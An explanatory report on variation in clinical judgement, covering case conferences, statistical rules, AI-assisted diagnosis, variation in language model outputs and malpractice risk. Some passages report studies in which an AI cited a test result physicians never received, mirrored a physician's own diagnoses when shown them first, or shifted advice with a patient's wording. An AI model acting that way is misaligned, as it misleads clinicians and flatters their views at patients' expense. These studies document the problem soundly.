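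Boards at four Danish hospitals had disagreed about 16 of 60 invented lung cancer cases. *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* (Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a national meeting where 52 specialists, seated with their regional colleagues, reconsidered 15 of the hardest cases. The groups agreed on the cancer's stage in ten cases, up from three, and on whether to attempt a cure in eight, up from none. They agreed on everything, including the treatment, in only three.

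Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the organisers picked the cases with the worst disagreement, and part of that disagreement was presumably occasion noise that would not recur in the same form. The same specialists also presented the scans to every group, and groups that disagreed could discuss the case together. Three of the remaining disagreements about attempting a cure arose because the case descriptions omitted how fit the patient was, and another vote could not have supplied that information.

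### Which cases merit the time

Conferences use a lot of specialists' time. *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, a study of three British teams, found that an average of nine core members attended and that meetings lasted nearly two hours. According to *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, such teams spent about two and a half to three and a half minutes on each patient. At three minutes, nine specialists spend a combined 27 minutes on each patient, not counting preparation.

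Teams could spend less time on simple cases. In *Validation of the Measure of Case‐Discussion Complexity*, British boards took an average of a little over one minute for the simplest cases and four and a half minutes for the most complex. American boards took eight to nine minutes regardless of complexity, although they had very few simple cases.

Specialists can save time by giving separate opinions first and meeting only about the patients they disagree on. A meeting of nine specialists that spends three minutes on each patient uses 27 minutes of specialist time per patient. If three specialists first spend three minutes each on every patient, and 30% of patients then need the full meeting, the average falls to about 17 minutes. Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which a doctor consults a colleague only after disagreeing with a group of language models or feeling unsure.

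Doctors' own doubts miss some of the cases that need a second opinion. In the biopsy simulation, second opinions also improved the diagnoses of slides that the first pathologist had not found difficult. Comparing independent readings would catch some of those errors, but if all the readers make the same mistake, the case will not be flagged for discussion.

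## Tests of statistical rules and AI assistance

A statistical rule reduces noise by replacing judges with a formula, rather than adding more judges as pooling does. The formula might give points for age, blood pressure and test results and convert the total into a risk. The same inputs always produce the same output, so the result doesn't depend on which doctor is on duty or how late the clinic is running. If every doctor in a hospital adopts the formula's answer, that eliminates level noise, occasion noise and the variation caused by doctors' personal reactions to particular patients.

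A formula's own errors still affect every patient with the same inputs. Suppose doctors estimate a man's risk of a heart attack, and their estimates are 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their mean squared error is 2² + 10² = 104. A formula that always puts him 6 points too high has three times their bias but a mean squared error of 36. If the formula were 11 points too high, its mean squared error would be 121, which is worse than the doctors'.

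A formula can't remove noise from its inputs. If one doctor records a patient's chest pain as typical of heart disease and another records it as atypical, the formula will give the same patient two different risks.

### Formulas against clinicians

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as recovery from psychosis or success in training. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

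In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 psychologists who had each rated 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the test scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formula, so it could only imitate the psychologist. Robyn Dawes later reported the results, along with those of some other formulas, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

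| Who or what made the judgement | Average correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The psychologists | 0.28 |
| Formulas imitating the psychologists | 0.31 |
| A formula giving every score equal weight | 0.34 |
| A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

A formula that imitates a clinician's judgements can be more accurate than the clinician because it leaves out the clinician's inconsistency. Suppose a formula correlates 0.8 with a psychologist's ratings, and the rest of the variation in those ratings is random. If the formula correlates 0.40 with the true diagnosis, the psychologist's ratings will correlate only 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 with it. If the psychologist had noticed something useful that the formula missed, the gap would be smaller, or the ratings would be more accurate than the formula.

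The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, and the equal weights did even better, so the psychologists' own weighting of the scores seems to have added little. Most of the benefit came from using the right scores, counting each in the right direction, and doing it the same way every time.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine, psychology and some other fields. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Where the two were about equal, a formula might still have been worth using because it is cheap and judges all patients by the same rule.

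A more recent comparison, by Divard and colleagues (2022), measured noise as well as accuracy. They gave nine transplant doctors the records of 400 people who had received a kidney a year earlier, with 44 pieces of information about each, and asked them to estimate the chance that each kidney would still be working years later. The intraclass correlation of the estimates was 0.58, so about 42% of the variation did not come from differences between the patients. The doctors also tended to overestimate the risk of failure.

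A statistical system called iBox predicted which transplanted kidneys would fail better than the doctors did. Given one patient whose kidney failed and one whose kidney lasted, it ranked the first as higher risk about 79% of the time. However, the doctors worked only from records. In a clinic, they might have learned that a patient had stopped taking anti-rejection tablets.

### When to override a rule

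Meehl gave an example of when to overrule a formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, yet anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. In most of the eight studies that favoured clinicians in the meta-analysis, the clinicians had more information than the formula.

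Doctors are tempted to make too many exceptions to a statistical rule, because every patient is unusual in some way. Suppose a yes-or-no rule is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor overrides it for 100 of them because they seem different. If that impression is unrelated to the rule's mistakes, the rule would have been right for about 80 of those 100 patients, so the doctor introduces about 80 errors and corrects about 20. Accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%. If the doctor instead overrides the rule only 10 times, for facts as plain as a broken leg, and is right nine times, accuracy rises to 80.8%.

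Overriding a yes-or-no rule therefore helps only if the doctor is right in more than half of the overridden cases. This is most likely when the fact that prompts the override is certain, is not already in the rule, and has an obvious effect on the outcome. A patient's age or family history of heart disease would usually not qualify, because the rule would already include it. Abaluck and colleagues' study of blood thinners suggests that doctors' ordinary departures from a rule often don't help either.

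Doctors also override rules for reasons unrelated to the patient. They remember a rule's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen a formula make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. A doctor who has to explain a death to a family may also prefer to have made the decision personally.

### Whether AI makes clinicians agree

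Most medical AI leaves the decision to the doctor, so it can't remove noise the way a formula would. It gives every doctor the same advice about a case, but their judgements will converge only if they follow it.

Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, asked 13 American physicians to look for abnormalities in 750 ultrasound images. The physicians saw every image twice, at least 28 days apart, once unaided and once with the software's findings. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, used a similar design. They asked eight French pathologists to sort 115 biopsies, mostly from the larynx, into four categories from normal tissue to invasive cancer.

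Two studies tested AI for finding broken bones. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* studied children with brittle bone disease, and in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians looked for hip fractures. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, students and pathologists scored markers including Ki67, which shows the share of a tumour's cells that are dividing. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system with six readers and the scans of 100 patients in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*.

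| Task | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities on fetal ultrasound | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Biopsies of the larynx | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Hip fractures in children | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Ki67 scores, students only | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Suspicion of cancer on prostate MRI | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The rows use different statistics, so figures can be compared only within a row. The ultrasound study's figures are rank correlations, which measure how similarly two readers order the images. The study writes them as 26% and 72% in places, but they are not the percentage of images on which readers agreed.

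AI assistance therefore usually made clinicians agree more, sometimes much more. But if the students just accepted the software's Ki67 score, they would agree almost perfectly whether the score was right or wrong. The ultrasound study is more encouraging because accuracy rose too. Physicians recognised 89% of the abnormalities with AI and 54% without it, and they raised fewer false alarms. But some of the researchers work for Sonio, which makes the software, and a third of the images were abnormal, far more than in routine scans.

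Readers in the prostate study changed only 35 of their 600 ratings after seeing the AI's findings, so agreement did not rise. They lowered 15 suspicious ratings, five of them for patients who had significant cancer, and raised eight low ones, only one of them for a patient who had significant cancer. Thus 11 of these 23 changes were in the right direction, about as many as would be expected by chance.

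The readers of the prostate scans had given their own rating immediately before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Winkel and colleagues had earlier tested the same product with a gap between the sessions, and kappa for one important threshold rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the version of the rating scale, but it is plausible that advice reduces noise less when doctors have already committed themselves to a rating.

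### Readers who gain and readers who don't

Assistance could also reduce noise by helping the weakest readers most. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model* tested a system for classifying masses near the ovaries. With its help, junior radiologists' accuracy on one set of images rose from 65.2% to 82.9%, while the expert's rose from 81.6% to 86.5%. The gap between them shrank from 16 points to less than 4, although a single expert is a weak basis for comparison.

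*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a study in which 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a language model's suggestions. Blood specialists scored higher than other doctors when working alone, but the groups did not differ significantly after seeing the suggestions. With seven doctors in each group and five cases, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

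*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI predictions affected 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The effect varied widely between radiologists. Years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and earlier use of AI did not reliably predict it, and less accurate radiologists did not consistently benefit more from AI assistance.

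Small studies can exaggerate how much weak readers gain from AI, because a reader who scores badly in the first session has often been unlucky as well as unskilled, and would probably score somewhat better the second time without help. Luck is unlikely to explain every gain, though. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a type of blocked bowel in children. One correctly cleared only 55% of the healthy children alone but about 93% with AI, level with the other two radiologists.

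The same three radiologists recognised about half of the children who were ill, with or without the AI's help. Detecting these children was the AI's main strength, and it recognised 82% of them on its own. The radiologists seem to have accepted its negative findings more readily than its positive ones, so it reduced one kind of disagreement without helping them detect more illness.

Experienced readers may also disagree less even without AI. In a mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, agreement (kappa) rose with AI assistance from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants, though chance could explain either rise. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians' accuracy in radiology cases depended on how a language model presented its answer.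 Two hospitals using the same model could therefore get different results if it presented its answers differently.

### When the AI is wrong

In the essay *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac describes two experiments that deliberately gave doctors bad advice. In the first, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting an AI. Half of the physicians were offered only accurate suggestions. For the others, three of the six suggestions contained errors. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

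The physicians with accurate advice averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. All the physicians had just taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the drop, but the trial can't show this because everyone took it. No group worked without AI, so the trial also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

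Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. One biased version diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy. On these figures, an AI would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if its predictions were biased for more than about a fifth of patients.

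Bad advice matters especially for noise because it can lead clinicians to make the same errors instead of different ones. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated. If both read every scan, they will both miss only 1% of the cancers. If both then start to follow an AI that misses 5%, each will miss half as many cancers as before, but they will miss the same ones, so the pair will miss 5%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers even without AI, so the actual increase would be smaller. But a hospital that relies on a second reader to catch the first one's mistakes could lose some of that protection even as each reader's own results improve.

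Thirty-nine of the larynx biopsy slides contained invasive cancer, so the eight pathologists made 312 readings of cancers. They missed the cancer in about 54 of these readings when working alone and in 35 when using the AI. The AI itself missed six of the 39 cancers, and 19 of the 35 misses were on those six slides. Pathologists using the AI therefore missed the cancer in about 40% of readings where the AI was wrong and 6% of the others.

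Some of those six slides were hard, and pathologists had also missed the cancer on two of them without AI. But in five readings, a pathologist who had recognised the cancer without AI missed it with AI. The software had marked its answers on all six slides as low-confidence. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that specialists who misdiagnosed these slides were closer to the right diagnosis, while less experienced pathologists accepted answers that were far off.

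In the ultrasound study, the readers followed 76% of the AI's false alarms and 70% of its misses. The false alarms are clearer evidence that the AI influenced the readers, who had wrongly reported an abnormality in only about 19% of normal cases when working alone. The images the AI got wrong may have been unusually confusing, but that would hardly explain so large a difference. The figure for misses is harder to interpret because the readers had missed 46% of abnormalities without help.

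Doctors can resist wrong advice when the error is obvious enough. In the study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. But these were cases where at least five radiologists rejected the same advice, and a radiologist working alone can't see what colleagues would have said.

One proposed safeguard is to have doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's, much as members of a case conference can vote before they talk. According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode recommends this in a review and wants developers to build it into their software. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weak so far. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, 48 physicians judged heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.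 It would still give the hospital a record of how often its doctors disagreed before the AI made their judgements more alike.

### How noisy language models are

A language model usually chooses each word with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same case, even though people may use it like a fixed rule. This variation is equivalent to occasion noise.

*Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source* measured consistency using 40 invented cases of a dislocated shoulder. Two people each entered all the cases into ChatGPT, and its treatment plans matched in 28 of them, or 70%. Three specialists were unanimous in only 32.5% of the cases, and three residents in 35%.

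Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because three people are less likely to all agree than two. If two of the three residents had agreed in every case where they were not unanimous, a random pair would have agreed in 57% of cases, the highest rate possible. ChatGPT was therefore more consistent with itself than the residents were with one another. A fairer comparison would be with a doctor who judged the same cases twice, but the study did not include one.

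Many evaluations do not measure this noise. *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* entered each case only once per model and acknowledged that the answers might have changed on a second attempt. A developer can remove most of the randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next word, or reduce it by running each case several times and taking the most common answer. Neither step corrects an error that the model makes every time.

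They also would not prevent the answer from changing with the wording. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect their care, such as by adding typing errors or more hesitant language. GPT-4 and three other models became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise the patient to manage the problem at home. Patients who write hesitantly could face a bias, because the changes pushed the advice in one direction. The advice to any one patient would also depend on how they happened to type that day.

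A doctor's own opinion can also change the AI's answer. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bihorac summarises, 70 physicians worked through written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The physicians' scores were similar, 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second. But in 58 exchanges the team examined more closely, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had received them first, and 3% of the time if it had not.

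Some of this overlap may be reasonable, since a physician's list can contain good ideas. But two doctors who suspect different diseases could consult the same AI about the same patient and each get support for their own diagnosis. They would then still disagree, and both would be more confident. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion would therefore need to leave their own diagnosis out of the prompt.

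Results can also depend on which model is used. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) compared how eleven models and eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Five of the eleven models matched or beat the clinicians' overall agreement with the reference answers, a weighted kappa of 0.52. Several models sometimes confused the lowest class with the highest, which no clinician did. The clinicians also varied, with individual kappas from 0.15 to 0.93, so the quality of the advice a patient receives might depend on which model or clinician gives it.

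Models can also agree with one another but differ from doctors. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), a panel of physicians judged 44 cases on topics such as consent and confidentiality, and agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.77. ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaMA agreed with one another nearly as well (0.73), but their kappas with the physicians' consensus were only 0.32 for ChatGPT, 0.14 for LLaMA and about zero for Gemini. Someone who consulted all three could therefore mistake their agreement for confirmation of an answer that the physicians rejected. After the researchers adapted the models to the panel's judgements, the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82.

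### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Current systems can be far more accurate than doctors on difficult written cases. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a peer-reviewed test of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, explains that the system starts with little information, selects questions and tests, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as the results come in. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts working together.

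The table gives the results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | 304 complex published cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with reference works, 22% without | 47% |

The test measured accuracy, but very high accuracy also limits noise. If a system is right in 83% of cases, two runs of it must both be right, and so agree, in at least 66% of them. Two physicians who are each right in 36% of cases might never both be right about the same case. Replacing physicians with such a system would probably reduce noise on cases like these, even if its wrong answers varied between runs.

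The physicians were generalists working alone on very unusual diseases, and in a hospital many of them would have called a specialist. The gap was smaller for the more typical emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a different emergency test in which the gap was smaller still, with an OpenAI model right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. Microsoft next plans to let patients at a Boston hospital talk to its system and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. This could show how often the two disagree about real patients.

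### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors who disagree with an AI may also have to consider the legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a study in which mock jurors considered invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of jurors supported the patient's side. Both shares were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem.

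The jurors had some reason for this reaction, because a warning that a radiologist ignores is evidence that the problem was visible. But they saw only a case in which the warning was right. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of those and 50 of the healthy ones. A radiologist who dismissed all 59 flags would be right about 50 patients and wrong about nine, and only those nine could bring such a case. Fewer jurors in the study ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which suggests that they had overestimated its reliability.

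If radiologists order another scan whenever the AI flags something, they will all make the same decision for those 59 patients, but 50 of the patients will have a scan they didn't need. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. It would reduce noise without improving judgement, and it would discourage radiologists from overriding the AI when it is wrong.

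Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, points out that a doctor may be liable both for relying on a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool, and suggests that hospitals adopt rules protecting clinicians who override a flawed tool. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Such a law would protect a doctor who follows bad advice, but would do less for one who, like those the mock jurors punished, rejects good advice in the honest belief that it is wrong.
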